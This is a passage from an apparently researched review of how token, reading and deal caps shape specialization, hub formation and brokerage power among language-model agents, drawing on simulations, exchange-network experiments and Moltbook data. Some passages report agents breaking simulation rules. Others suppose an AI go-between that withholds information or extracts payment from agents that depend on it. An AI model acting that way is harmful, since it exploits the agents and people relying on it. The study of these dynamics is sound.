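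They also tested whether the agents' psychology produced the result. The agents had added modules that rated other agents' actions emotionally, judged their conduct morally and tracked how close each relationship was. Removing all these modules changed the lock-in score from 0.971 to 0.979 for agents running on DeepSeek-V3 and left it at 0.833 for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The modules are therefore not needed for a high score. The figures for a third model, GPT-4o-mini, add little evidence because they match those for DeepSeek-V3 to the last digit on four measures, which is very unlikely in separate simulations and suggests a reporting error.

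Ji and colleagues infer that specialization comes largely from the language models themselves. But the production rules were the same in every run, so they could explain it just as well. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to switch off the effect of practice or let agents replace one good with another. The experiment shows that agents reach high lock-in scores without the added psychology, but not how much the required mix of goods contributes to those scores.

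### Proposals and authority

The psychological modules had a much larger effect on how agents tried to direct each other. Without the modules, the share of the DeepSeek agents' proposals that concerned another agent's work fell from 44 percent to 14 percent. The rest were plans for the agent's own work. Decision authority measures how closely the other agents' eventual division of labor matches what an agent proposed, from near 0 for a poor match to near 1 for a close one. Its average fell from 0.186 to 0.056 without the modules.

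Agents that made more proposals had more authority. With symmetric skills, one standard deviation more proposals went with 0.820 standard deviations more authority, after controlling for other factors. With complementary skills, the figure was 0.780. Authority did not reliably depend on how elaborately an agent spoke or how much benefit it had accumulated. Agents that adjusted their plans to meet the community's needs gained no authority with symmetric skills and only a little with complementary ones.

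Proposals and authority are linked partly by definition, because an agent that makes no proposals to others has an authority of zero. The measure also counts agreement as influence, because an agent's authority rises when it proposes what another agent was going to do anyway. A better test would be to withhold some proposals at random and see whether the other agents then act differently.

Clan membership mattered mainly because it affected who made proposals. When skills were symmetric, agents who both belonged to a clan and felt close to their community had more authority, but this advantage was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the number of proposals. Only 6.9 percent of proposals crossed from one clan to the other. The researchers had set the clans and initial relationships in advance, so these divisions did not originate with the agents.

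The simulation also let each agent suggest plans for at most three others in each of the two discussions per round. This limit may have kept the most active agents from gaining even more authority, but the researchers did not vary it.

### Bidding for tasks

In *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let 20 GPT-4 agents bid for household tasks, such as fetching an object, over 50 rounds. Each task required two to four of ten skills. A program chose among the bidders, favoring those with suitable skills, a good reputation and little other work. After each task, the program moved the agent's skill ratings towards its latest performance, so an agent that did well became more likely to get similar tasks. The agents bid on 92 percent of tasks in the first round and on 55 percent from round 40 onward.

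Qi and colleagues report that specialization emerged, citing four agents that ended up with the same strongest skill and three that shared another. But such clusters are common by chance. If the strongest skill of each of 20 agents were picked at random from ten skills, four or more agents would share one in about 87 percent of cases. The agents also had unequal skills from the start.

In the same experiment, however, the agents became choosier about tasks without becoming more specialized in their skills. Qi and colleagues measured how evenly each agent's ratings were spread over the ten skills, using entropy, which is higher for a more even spread. Average entropy was 2.31 at the start and 2.315 at the end, and they write that the agents "retained generalist profiles".

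A formula determined whether an agent succeeded, based on its listed skills and how busy it was. GPT-4's actual ability to do the task played no part, so even a clear trend would have been little evidence about GPT-4. Being busy lowered an agent's chances of success, which is a kind of capacity limit, but the researchers did not compare different strengths of that limit.

### Restricted jobs and assigned roles

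In some simulated societies, the rules determine much of who does what. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AIvilization, an online world with tens of thousands of agents, whose human users set their long-term goals and can give them direct orders. Jobs there fall into six tiers, with higher tiers requiring higher levels of education and housing. Some jobs are also open only to a fixed share of the population. If that share is 28 percent, only the most educated 28 percent of agents can qualify, so the requirement rises as other agents study more.

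Under this explicit cap on access to work, agents do sort themselves into different jobs. Wealth rises with education, and agents working as chief executives, school principals and hospital directors are the richest. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this hierarchy follows from the rules, and that what emerges is how individual agents find their places in it. Users also influenced where agents ended up, as those that reached high-status jobs had often received early instructions from their users to study before working. The researchers didn't change the shares, so they could not measure how the cap affected the range of jobs or the gap between rich and poor.

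*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five worlds of ten agents each for 15 days. Each agent's instructions assigned it a role, such as scientist, engineer or conflict mediator, but did not restrict what it could do. All five worlds had the same roles, rules and starting resources. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

In the Claude Sonnet 4.6 world, all ten agents survived, cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and committed no crimes. In the Grok 4.1 Fast world, all the agents were dead within four days. One agent, a "risk researcher", broke the rules in 3.6 percent of its actions when it ran on Grok among other Grok agents, but in only 0.07 percent when it ran on Claude in the mixed world. The other agents around it also differed, so the model may not explain the whole gap, but the assigned role clearly did not determine its behavior.

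Agents also took on work outside their roles. In the mixed world, a Claude agent whose role was "community anchor" published a statistical analysis of 2,110 actions and built on earlier papers, including one by the other Claude agent. Akkil and colleagues describe the pair as a self-organized research program. This is a good example of agents choosing their own work, but one case doesn't show that the whole group divided its labor.

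The agents started with equal resources but did not stay equal. In the mixed world, the Gini coefficient for compute credits, the currency that agents held and traded, was 0.59 at the end. Only three agents were still alive, and the coefficient cannot exceed 0.67 for three agents, so one of them must have held about nine tenths of the credits. The experiment does not show whether a larger or smaller starting budget would have prevented this concentration.

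### What a test of the cap would look like

None of these experiments compares how the same language-model agents divide their work under a tight and a loose cap. In the Energy Society, where agents also choose their jobs, Hansen and colleagues changed the price of tokens rather than a cap. In other simulations, Ji and colleagues capped each response at 512 tokens and Qi and colleagues at 1,024, but neither group reports trying other limits. Many of the responses were short plans or ratings, so these caps may not have constrained the agents.

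Researchers could test the effect of scarcity directly in Ji and colleagues' simulation by changing the single number that sets each agent's labor. Halving it would slow learning but barely change the reward for specializing. In the last round, a specialist would produce 39 percent more than a generalist instead of 37 percent. If agents then divided their labor very differently, their response to scarcity would be a more likely cause than the small change in the gain from practice. Halving the number of tokens per response would test something else, because agents might have less room to plan and negotiate but would have the same amount of labor to divide.

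## Who becomes the hub when agents can read only so much?

Researchers have varied how much language-model agents may read from one another, but rarely how much work they may do. If a hub can't read everyone's messages, either some agents go unheard or relays have to condense the messages first. Which happens depends on the size of the limit, the model, and whether the agents can agree on who should do the reading.

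### How many agents can report to one hub?

*The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994) models this problem in companies, where workers need time to absorb what others send them. The most efficient networks in the model are centralized, and people delegate tasks to subordinates only when they are overloaded.

A language model has a harder limit, its context window, which is the amount of text it can read at once. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, calculate that a hub with a window of *W* tokens can read at most *W*/*m* messages of *m* tokens each. If *W* = 100,000 and *m* = 5,000, the hub can read messages from 20 agents in a star, where every agent reports directly to it. A larger group can form a tree, in which each relay reads messages from 20 agents and sends one message to the level above. A tree with two levels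 holds 20 × 20 = 400 agents, and one with three levels holds 8,000.

A tree loses detail because each relay reads 100,000 tokens and passes on 5,000, so 95 percent of the text never reaches the hub. Messages of 1,000 tokens would allow a star of 100 agents, but the senders would have to leave things out.

A tighter reading limit can make relays necessary. If *W* falls to 50,000, the star holds only ten agents, so a group of 15 that used to report directly to the hub needs relays. A bigger overall budget doesn't help, because it allows more agents or longer reasoning but doesn't let the hub read more.

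Liu and colleagues prove that, without a reading limit, a star is at least as good as any other arrangement. A hub that reads everything could do whatever the relays would have done, and it also has the details they would have left out. The proof assumes that the hub makes the best possible use of what it reads, which real models may not do. *AgentFugue* (2026) describes a system of web-searching agents that share their findings through a common hub. With two agents, the researchers tried five hub budgets ranging from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens per agent, and accuracy was highest at 32,000. Smaller budgets cut off evidence, and larger ones filled the hub with outdated material. A model's useful reading limit may therefore be well below its official one.

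A hub can also be too slow. *Optimal network topologies for local search with congestion*, by Guimerà, Díaz-Guilera and colleagues, models a network in which each member can pass on one message per time step on average, and messages travel between random pairs. In a star with 32 members, the queue at the hub grows without end if each of the other members sends more than about one message every 31 steps. A computer search found that the best network was a star when traffic was light and had no hub when traffic was heavy. The best network switched abruptly from one to the other, with no intermediate form. A group that needs one agent to combine everything can't give up its hub, so relays are its main alternative.

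### When do relays lose the answer?

The "phase transition" in Liu and colleagues' title concerns trees of agents that vote. Suppose that every agent answers the same yes-or-no question and is right slightly more often than chance. Each relay reads *b* answers and passes on the majority view. Let an agent's bias be twice its accuracy minus one, so that it is 0 at chance and 1 for an agent that is always right. One level of the tree multiplies a small bias by

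α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × *g*)

where γ is the share of the bias that survives when an agent sends its answer, ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors, and *g* is the gain from majority voting. The gain is 1.5 for three answers, 1.875 for five and 3.52 for 19. If α is above 1, each level strengthens a weak signal until it levels off. Otherwise the signal fades, and a deep enough tree does no better than a coin toss.

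For example, suppose γ and ρ are both 0.5. If relays read 19 answers each, α is 1.13 and the signal grows. If they can read only five, α is 0.72. Agents that are right 60 percent of the time would then produce a final answer that is right at most 54 percent of the time after three levels. The agents and their messages are equally good in both cases, so the tighter reading limit alone makes the tree nearly useless.

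Even if a tree improves as it grows, it is worthwhile only if it outperforms a single agent given the same budget. In this model, a tree's bias grows at most with the square root of the number of agents, so the tree cannot outpace a single agent that improves faster than that with more compute.

Liu and colleagues checked the formula on votes simulated under their assumptions. With five answers per relay and γ = 0.6, the formula predicts a switch from growth to collapse at a correlation of about 0.24, and the simulation agreed closely. This confirms the mathematics but is not evidence about language models.

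*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026) did test a threshold on language models, though in groups without a hub. Each of 32 agents judged a claim, read some of the others' opinions and could change its mind over several rounds. Fukushima first measured how a single agent running on Llama 3.1 8B responded to messages, then used this to calculate that a group could not settle on the wrong answer if its members read fewer than 6.4 of the 31 others on average. Agents that read less would rely more on their own judgment, which in these measurements leaned towards the right answer.

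The prediction failed. Over 1,414 trials, the right answer won less than half the time from every starting point, and only 28 to 45 percent of the time when three quarters of the agents began with it. The wording of a claim affected the model's answer before it read any messages. For the claims in these trials, that effect favored the right answer less than Fukushima had assumed. Groups using a second model behaved as calculated in 15 of 16 conditions. How much agents read can therefore change what a group concludes, but a threshold calculated for one set of claims may not hold for another.

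### Four agents that may each read one message

Voting helps little when each agent knows something the others don't. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on decisions from law, finance, medicine and software. Splitting the decisive facts among a team lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one model. The rate fell by another 19.9 points when agents had to find the facts in longer documents.

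The best way to communicate depended on which agents knew which facts. On the legal tasks, when the whole team already knew one of the facts, letting each speaker choose the next worked 3.9 points better than having everyone speak at once. When the team included an agent with no decisive fact, letting speakers choose worked 9.8 points worse.

Psychologists and economists have long given people similar tasks. In the laboratory task from *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, each member of a group holds some of the information, and the group has to put it together and make a decision. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* adds a limit on reading and lets the agents decide how to deal with it.

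Each group has four identical agents running on Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. In each task, the agents choose among three options. The facts that all four know favor a wrong option, while facts that are each known to only one agent favor the right option when combined. Each agent starts with the right to read one message, which it can transfer to another agent. An agent can therefore read messages from all three others directly only if two of them give it their rights. Message headers show whose facts each message contains, so agents can avoid using a right on a message with nothing new.

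When agents could transfer their rights freely, a hub formed in about a third of the runs. Accuracy across all these runs was 67.7 percent, compared with 49.6 percent when transfers were forbidden. A single agent that has all the facts is right about 94 percent of the time. If groups with a hub did equally well, and groups without one did no better than those forbidden to transfer rights, overall accuracy would be about 65 percent. Hubs can therefore account for most of the gain.

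An agent became the hub because other agents gave it their rights to read. All four agents ran on the same model and started with the same right to read, so the hub had no initial advantage in ability or reading rights. The agents held different facts, which may have influenced their choice of hub, or the choice may have been chance.

### Relays under a cap

Agents built relays instead when He and colleagues capped how many rights one agent could hold, mostly in trees with two levels. In a group of four, a relay can open one agent's message and send that agent's facts on together with its own. The final reader then needs only two rights, one for the relay's message and one for the fourth agent's. Accuracy was 0.689 with relaying and 0.571 when agents could send only their own facts.

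The table shows the results for each way of organizing the group. "Cost" is the number of independent agents that could have run on the tokens the group used.

| Organization | Accuracy, free transfers | Cost, free transfers | Accuracy, capped | Cost, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers (free) or no relaying (capped) | 0.496 | 20.3 | 0.571 | 37.0 |
| Agents organize themselves | 0.677 | 21.3 | 0.689 | 40.7 |
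| The same, with a planning round | 0.822 | 18.3 | 0.677 | 44.4 |
| Instructions the model wrote from the rules | 0.879 | 9.2 | 0.732 | 40.2 |
| Instructions the model revised after practice | 0.862 | 9.7 | 0.840 | 25.0 |
| Hub (free) or tree (capped) designed by the researchers | 0.863 | 11.3 | 0.802 | 10.8 |

The capped groups and the groups with written instructions worked on only 56 of the 65 tasks, so not all the figures are directly comparable. On those 56 tasks, self-organized groups with free transfers scored 0.690 at a cost of 23.4. The cap therefore left accuracy unchanged but raised the cost by about three quarters. Because He and colleagues changed the cap itself, this comparison is direct evidence of its effect.

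Relays had an easy job in this experiment because a tool copied facts word for word, and the program rejected any forwarded line that wasn't one of the original facts. This prevented the loss of detail seen in Liu and colleagues' trees. Relays that have to summarize long documents would probably do worse. The limit was also artificial, since a few short facts fit easily into any context window. When He and colleagues had agents forward their facts to one another without this limit, accuracy was 0.959 at a cost of 6.2.

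### The cost of agreeing on a hub

Self-organizing groups used about two thirds of their tokens on coordination. With free transfers and a planning round, waiting took 26 percent of tokens and negotiation, which includes transferring rights, took 41 percent. With a planning round under the cap, waiting took 38 percent. The program called every active agent at every step, so even agents with nothing to do used tokens. According to an estimate by He and colleagues, not calling waiting agents would cut the capped group's cost from 44.4 to 27.7 at best, if accuracy stayed the same. A good part of the cost of relays may therefore come from how the program schedules agents, which a developer could change.

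To judge whether coordination was worth the tokens it used, He and colleagues compared each group with independent agents that used the same number of tokens but couldn't communicate. The self-organized groups beat a majority vote among such agents. This is an easy test, because agents that know only some of the facts mostly vote for the wrong option. In a harder test, the independent agents succeed if any one of them is right, which assumes that someone could always pick out the right answer. With free transfers, the self-organized groups scored 0.677 on this test, below the independent agents' 0.80. The designed hub beat its independent agents by 0.863 to 0.73, partly because it used only about half as many tokens, so they had fewer to use as well.

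The agents could think of a good plan but had trouble agreeing on one. When the model wrote instructions for its own group from the rules alone, it described the same kind of hub, and groups that followed those instructions did about as well as groups with the designed hub. A planning round also helped, because it let agents agree on who would read before anyone started.

Under the cap, however, planning brought no gain, and instructions written from the rules raised accuracy only to 0.732. The model then revised its instructions over four rounds of practice, using descriptions of the groups' behavior but no answers. Accuracy rose to 0.840, and the cost fell by more than a third. Agents have more to learn under a cap because they must work out who should relay to whom. When transfers are free, the obvious plan is to give everything to one agent, so practice adds little.

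### Only one of six models often formed hubs

He and colleagues ran the experiment with free transfers on six models. The second column of the table shows how often a hub formed, the third how often agents transferred any rights, and the last how much allowing transfers changed accuracy.

| Model | Runs with a hub | Runs with a transfer | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 2.4% | +0.027 |
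| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 0.8% | −0.001 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0% | 0.4% | +0.025 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 34.5% | 61.1% | +0.181 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0% | 1.7% | +0.025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.5% | 37.2% | +0.036 |

Agents running on four of the models almost never gave up a right to read. Agents running on gpt-oss-120b gave one up in more than a third of runs, but a single agent seldom collected enough rights to read everything. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because gpt-oss-120b has more than four times as many parameters as the model that formed hubs. The same limit applied to all six models, so a reading limit makes a hub useful but doesn't ensure that agents create one.

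### Dividing up a shared collection of documents

In DocSweep, another of He and colleagues' tests, four agents can read the same collection of documents without asking permission, and they have to answer questions that draw on several of them. Each agent may take only 12 actions, too few to open every relevant document. The agents therefore have to divide the reading, but none of them has to become a hub.

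Self-organized agents answered only 20 percent of the questions correctly, although they could plan before reading and claim documents on a shared board. Their choices of documents overlapped, so they left some relevant ones unread. When the researchers had three agents split the documents and a fourth combine the findings, accuracy was 93 percent at a slightly lower cost. Instructions that the model wrote for its own group raised accuracy to 86 percent. A single plan that every agent followed worked far better than four agents' separate attempts to avoid overlap, even though both came from the same model.

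The gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary questions, because He and colleagues kept only questions that a single agent with 12 actions usually failed and that an agent able to read every relevant document could answer. They used the same model to select and answer the questions. They also never varied the 12-action limit, so DocSweep doesn't show how the agents' division of labor changes as the limit loosens.

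*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. Self-organizing agents, in groups of 4 to 256, invented their own roles, stayed out of tasks they weren't suited to and outperformed designed hierarchies by 14 percent. This required both a capable model and suitable rules for communication. Reading limits may explain part of the disagreement. The paper lists as an advantage of language-model agents that each can take in the full context of the organization, which the agents in DocSweep could not do. But the tasks, models and rules also differed, and no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of organization while tightening a reading limit.

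Agents may have little to organize when each can read everything it needs. In a test by He and colleagues on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, four agents could each see the whole question and shared a message board. The researchers could not confirm that the four did better than a single agent.

### A hub with nothing to gain

The hubs in He and colleagues' experiment had a good deal of influence, and the experiment's rules gave them more of it than their reading alone would have. Only an agent that held all the private facts could post an analysis, and the program sent each analysis to the whole group. Until step 16, the program also held back the other agents' answers unless an analysis had arrived.

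Such influence can do harm. In a related test without transfers, accuracy was 0.881 when agents saw everyone's facts together with free comments, and 0.959 when they forwarded only the facts. Arguments in some comments misled even agents who knew every fact, so a hub that wanted the group to choose the wrong option might sometimes have succeeded.

But the four agents shared one goal and returned one answer, so an agent lost nothing by giving up its right to read if the hub then found the right answer, and the hub gained nothing by hiding a fact or asking for something in return. The experiment shows that a reading cap can change who reads whom, but it doesn't test what a hub with its own interests could demand from the other agents. He and colleagues' design could be adapted to test this. If each agent were rewarded only for its own answer, and the reward for a right answer were larger when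 fewer others had it, agents might refuse to give up their reading rights, or a hub might withhold its analysis.

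## When does a go-between gain power over the others?

If agents have separate interests, a go-between could ask for a vote, a favor or part of a reward before it passes anything on. How much it can get depends on how well the others could manage without it. Sociologists and economists have studied this question since the 1960s, mostly in groups of people. Their results suggest when a resource cap would give a go-between power over other AI agents.

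### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argues that power belongs to a relation between two parties and not to a person, since the same person may dominate one acquaintance and give in to another. In Emerson's theory, B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A can provide, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. The cost of using the alternatives counts too. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A:

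P(A over B) = D(B on A)

Power in this sense can exist without being used. It becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather not do, so a record of smooth cooperation doesn't rule it out. Two parties that badly need each other each have a lot of power over the other, even though neither has an advantage.

Emerson illustrates this with two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and take turns getting their way. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighborhood and meets A but not B. A now needs B less, while B needs A as much as before, so A gradually comes to dominate B. A's new power comes from the link to C, since A's own abilities haven't changed.

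The weaker party, B, can restore the balance in four ways. It can lose interest in what A offers, find other partners, give A status so that A values the relation more, or join forces with C so that A has to deal with both of them as one. Finding other partners is a particular threat to go-betweens, because B and C both have a reason to meet, and once they do, each has a partner besides A. Similarly, home builders who all borrow from a single lender have a reason to welcome another. A go-between therefore keeps its power only if something stops the others from forming new links. Among AI agents, a cap on tokens or messages could do that.

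### Bargaining when somebody is left out

Emerson and Karen Cook later tested these ideas in the laboratory, and many others followed. *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016) reviews the experiments. In the standard version, researchers randomly assign people to positions in a network, and linked pairs negotiate how to divide a fixed sum. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. In most experiments, each person can close only one deal per round.

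Suppose A can make only one deal per round, with either B or C, and B and C can't deal with each other. Each deal is worth ten points, to be split between the two agents who make it. Either B or C will end the round with nothing. If C asks for five points, B does better by asking for four, and C then does better by asking for three. The bidding stops when A gets nearly all ten. If A could make both deals, B and C would have no reason to undercut each other. A's power therefore comes partly from the limit on its own deals.

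In a 1978 experiment, Cook and Emerson varied how much different deals were worth. When all deals were equally valuable, the gap in earnings between the central person and the others nearly disappeared. It persisted when deals with the central person were worth more than deals among the others, even though everyone had the same number of possible partners. Later researchers distinguished networks in which a central person can win nearly everything from those in which the advantage is slight. According to *The incidence of strong power in complex exchange networks*, the large advantage is more likely when some people have only one possible partner, and when a person's partners can't deal with each other. Neuhofer and colleagues also report that power falls as the number of links in a network rises.

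Weaker parties used the remedies that Emerson described. In 1984, Cook and Gillmore let two weak people form a coalition against a stronger one. The weak people often did, especially when the power imbalance was large, and the coalition and the strong person then earned nearly equal amounts.

In *A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks* (Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues, 2010), 36 people played 54 one-minute games in which every link was worth $2 and each person could close only a limited number of deals. More links tended to raise a person's bargaining power, while a higher limit on deals tended to lower it. Some of the networks differed only in these limits, so the experiment comes close to isolating their effect.

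This effect is easiest to explain with a hub and three partners who can deal only with the hub. If everyone bargains as hard as possible, the results are as follows.

| Deals the hub may close | Hub's share of each $2 | Hub's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost $2 | almost $2 |
| 2 | almost $2 | almost $4 |
| 3 | $1 | $3 |

When the hub can make only one or two deals, at least one partner is left out, so the partners have to outbid each other. When it can make three, nobody is left out and the natural split is equal. The hub then closes one more deal than it would with a limit of two, but earns less. It may therefore have a reason not to increase its capacity, even if it could.

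Real people bargained less ruthlessly. More than a third of the deals in the experiment were equal splits, and extremely unequal ones were rare. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* predicts that people use their power less when they trade favors than when they negotiate binding deals, and an experiment partly supported its specific predictions. AI agents often pass information to each other without agreeing on a price, so experiments with binding deals may overstate what a go-between among them would demand.

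### Structural holes

Sociologists often describe a go-between as someone who fills a structural hole, which Ronald Burt's *Structural Holes* defines as a gap between two people who have complementary resources or information. The go-between gains an advantage by connecting them.

In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, Burt (2004) attributes part of this advantage to what brokers learn from different groups. Opinions and habits are more alike within groups than between them, so a person with contacts in several groups knows of options that people in any one group miss. Similarly, an AI agent that reads reports from both a testing team and a coding team might notice that they are working on the same bug.

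This advantage doesn't require anyone to depend on the broker. The two teams might lose little if the broker stopped reading their reports, and if they could reach each other in other ways, it couldn't demand anything for connecting them. Studies of companies have found that people who bridge structural holes tend to get promoted at different times from otherwise similar colleagues, but these findings don't show whether those people gained better ideas or control over others.

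### Why identical agents might form a star

*Structural holes in social networks* (Goyal and Vega-Redondo, 2007) isolates the part of a broker's advantage that comes from control. In its model, all agents are identical and choose their own links. Any two agents with a route between them produce a surplus of 1, which they share equally with every intermediary that lies on all routes between them. With *e* such intermediaries, each participant gets 1/(*e* + 2).

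In a star with five agents, the hub gets 1/2 from its direct link to each of the other four, or 2 in total. The four outer agents form six pairs, and each pair has to go through the hub and give it 1/3, which adds another 2 and brings the hub's total to 4. Each outer agent gets 1/2 from its link with the hub and 1/3 from its connection with each of the other three outer agents, or 1.5 in total. In a ring, every pair has two routes, one in each direction. No pair needs a particular intermediary, so each agent gets 1/2 from each of the other four, or 2 in total.

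| Network of five agents | Payoffs before link costs |
|---|---|
| Star | hub 4, others 1.5 each |
| Ring | 2 each |
| Line | middle 2.70, its neighbors 2.37 each, ends 1.28 each |

All three networks produce a total of 10, so the hub's gain comes entirely from the other agents. The gap widens as the group grows. In a star of 20 agents, the hub gets 66.5 and the others get 6.5 each.

The outer agents could bypass the hub by linking to each other, but links cost something. With a direct link, two outer agents would each get 1/2 from their exchange instead of 1/3, so the link isn't worth having if it costs each of them more than 1/6. In a working paper with the same title, Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005) prove that a star with five agents is stable if a link costs between 1/6 and 1. In large groups, the star is the only stable network that has any links, unless links cost less than 1/6.

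The equal ring is unstable in this version because agents can gain by removing routes. Two agents that aren't neighbors in a ring of five can link to each other and each drop one old link. This turns the ring into a line, with one of the two agents in the middle and the other next to it. Each still has two links, but their payoffs rise from 2 to 2.70 and 2.37 because others can no longer go around them.

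But the plan requires trust. If the agent meant to be in the middle secretly keeps its old link, it gets 3 minus the cost of one more link, while its partner gets only 1.58, less than it had in the ring. Goyal and Vega-Redondo show that a large ring can survive if agents make only deals that neither side would want to break.

The published version adds a cap on how many links each agent can have. With a cap of three, for example, five agents cannot form a star. Without a common hub, some routes pass through many intermediaries, so distant agents link to each other to avoid paying them all. The result is a ring, in which everyone earns the same. But the result expected in the working paper was several local hubs, each with its own outer agents, so the effect of the cap seems to depend on details of the model. *Structural holes in social networks: A remark* (Houy, 2009) extends the results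 on stars and rings to a stricter definition of a stable network.

A cap on the number of deals can strengthen a hub in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, while a cap on the number of links removes the hub in this model. These results are compatible because people in the experiment couldn't change the network, so a hub that could serve fewer of them left more without a deal. In the model, a capped hub can't connect to everyone, and the other agents can build routes around it.

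### Intermediaries that nobody can bypass

The model assumes that unavoidable intermediaries get equal shares and avoidable ones get nothing. Choi, Galeotti and Goyal (2014), in *Trading in Networks*, let intermediaries set their own prices instead. In their example, a tourist going from London to the Louvre can take a taxi, a bus or the Underground to the station, and has several options again in Paris, but has to take the Eurostar in between. They call an intermediary "critical" if it lies on every route, as the Eurostar does here.

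An experiment tested the idea with 156 students over 60 rounds. In each round, the computer randomly assigned the students new positions and picked a buyer and a seller, whose trade was worth 100 points. Every intermediary named a price, and the trade followed the cheapest route if the prices along it totaled at most 100. Some networks were rings of four, six or ten positions. Another was a ring of six positions, each of which was also the only contact of two outer positions. The table gives average results for the last 20 rounds.

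| Routes between buyer and seller | Share of the trade's value that intermediaries took |
|---|---|
| One route with one intermediary | 99% |
| One route with two intermediaries | 96% in total |
| Two routes that share one or two critical intermediaries | 62–83% |
| Two routes with no critical intermediary, in the same network | about 28% |
| Two routes in a simple ring | 5–20% |

Critical intermediaries, which every route must pass through, took 67 to 80 percent of the fees on routes that also had other intermediaries, even though the others were at least as numerous. In one arrangement, the critical intermediary charged about 50 points. The trade could then continue through either one further intermediary, which charged about 24, or three, which charged about 8 each. Competition equalized the total fees of these two alternatives but did not lower the critical intermediary's fee.

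Because positions changed at random, the differences can't be due to better bargainers holding better positions. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an intermediary gains power when it has no substitute, at least in small networks of people.

Common measures of centrality can mislead about a go-between's power. In a chain of four intermediaries, the two in the middle score higher on these measures, but all four are equally unavoidable, and Choi and colleagues' theory and experiments suggest they would charge the same price.

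The result may not carry over to large networks. In the experiments in *Trading in Complex Networks*, a trader's location had little effect on its price. Prices were higher and trade was less efficient in "small-world" networks, which combine tight clusters with a few long-distance links, than in random ones. Location may matter less in a large network because there are so many routes that few traders are unavoidable, but traders' pricing habits could also explain the finding.

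### Bridge agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts, while people are only supposed to watch. Researchers can look for brokers there among thousands of accounts instead of four or five.

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the first twelve days, when 15,083 accounts posted or commented. Of the accounts that commented, 63 percent did so in only one community, while one commented in 250. The paper describes the few accounts that span many communities as bridges across structural holes, or gaps between groups. Such bridges can shape how information flows between the groups.

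The communities may be less separate than this suggests. About 46 percent of all accounts posted or commented only once, so they couldn't appear in two communities. Of the roughly 3,300 accounts that posted at least twice, 36 percent posted in more than one community. Half of all accounts were active for less than two and a half minutes, which left little time to come to depend on another account.

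In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) collected a larger dataset of 39,924 accounts and about 1.5 million comments. They linked two accounts if one had commented on the other's post, and found a densely connected core of 343 accounts, 0.9 percent of the total. They then deleted accounts from the data and measured the largest group whose members were all still connected, directly or through other accounts. The table gives that group's size as a share of its original size.

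| Accounts deleted | At random | Those with comments from the most others | Those that commented on the most others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

The network of comments relied on a few very active accounts, one of which had written more than 120,000 comments. But a link in this network means only that one account commented on another, which doesn't show that either depended on the other. An account that falls out of the largest group may have lost only a comment it never answered. The deletions also gave the remaining accounts no chance to form new links, although a single comment on a public post is enough to form one on Moltbook.

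### Why a central position on Moltbook is not shown to be power

To show that a bridge agent had power in Emerson's sense, researchers would need to find other agents that wanted something from it, couldn't easily get it elsewhere, and gave way when it made a demand. Neither study measured any of these.

The measurements by Price and colleagues suggest that most bridge agents had substitutes, so they were probably more like intermediaries in a ring than like the Eurostar. When the researchers sorted accounts into groups by who commented on whom, 70 percent of the links ran between groups. The true number of links between groups was probably higher, because the researchers could collect at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments. Nobody has checked whether some small communities had only one link to the rest.

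Commenting widely also doesn't guarantee attention from others. Only about 1 percent of comment links ran in both directions. Price and colleagues ranked accounts by how much they commented on popular authors and, separately, by how much they attracted comments from such active commenters. No account was in the top 20 of both lists. An account that comments in 250 communities may have seen many ideas, as Burt's theory would suggest, but may have had little influence on any of those communities.

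It isn't clear that the bridges were AI agents acting on their own. Sodano and colleagues describe Moltbook as populated entirely by agents, but a security flaw disclosed in early February suggested that the platform barely checked whether a person or a program was behind an account. Price and colleagues conclude that it can't be determined from public data which accounts were agents, people or simple scripts. They also found signs of coordination, including 413 posts with the same title and a group of accounts that promoted one cryptocurrency. A person who tells an agent where to post could create a bridge that the agent would not have formed by itself.

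Power could also be harder to see when one person secretly controls several accounts. If the ten accounts that connect two communities all belong to one person, the communities seem to have ten separate routes between them, but that person could close them all at once. Counting accounts would then understate how much the communities depend on that person.

Neither study compared different resource caps, so Moltbook can't show whether scarcity creates brokers.

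### How a cap could create a real broker

Suppose that agents B and C can earn 100 credits by combining their results, and that A can pass messages between them. A direct link would use 5,000 tokens, which cost 10 credits. A can charge at most 10 credits, because B and C would set up the link themselves if A asked for more. Now suppose that a cap on tokens leaves B and C with fewer than 5,000 to spare. They can't set up the link at any price, so A could ask for almost all of the 100 credits, even though its own resources haven't changed.

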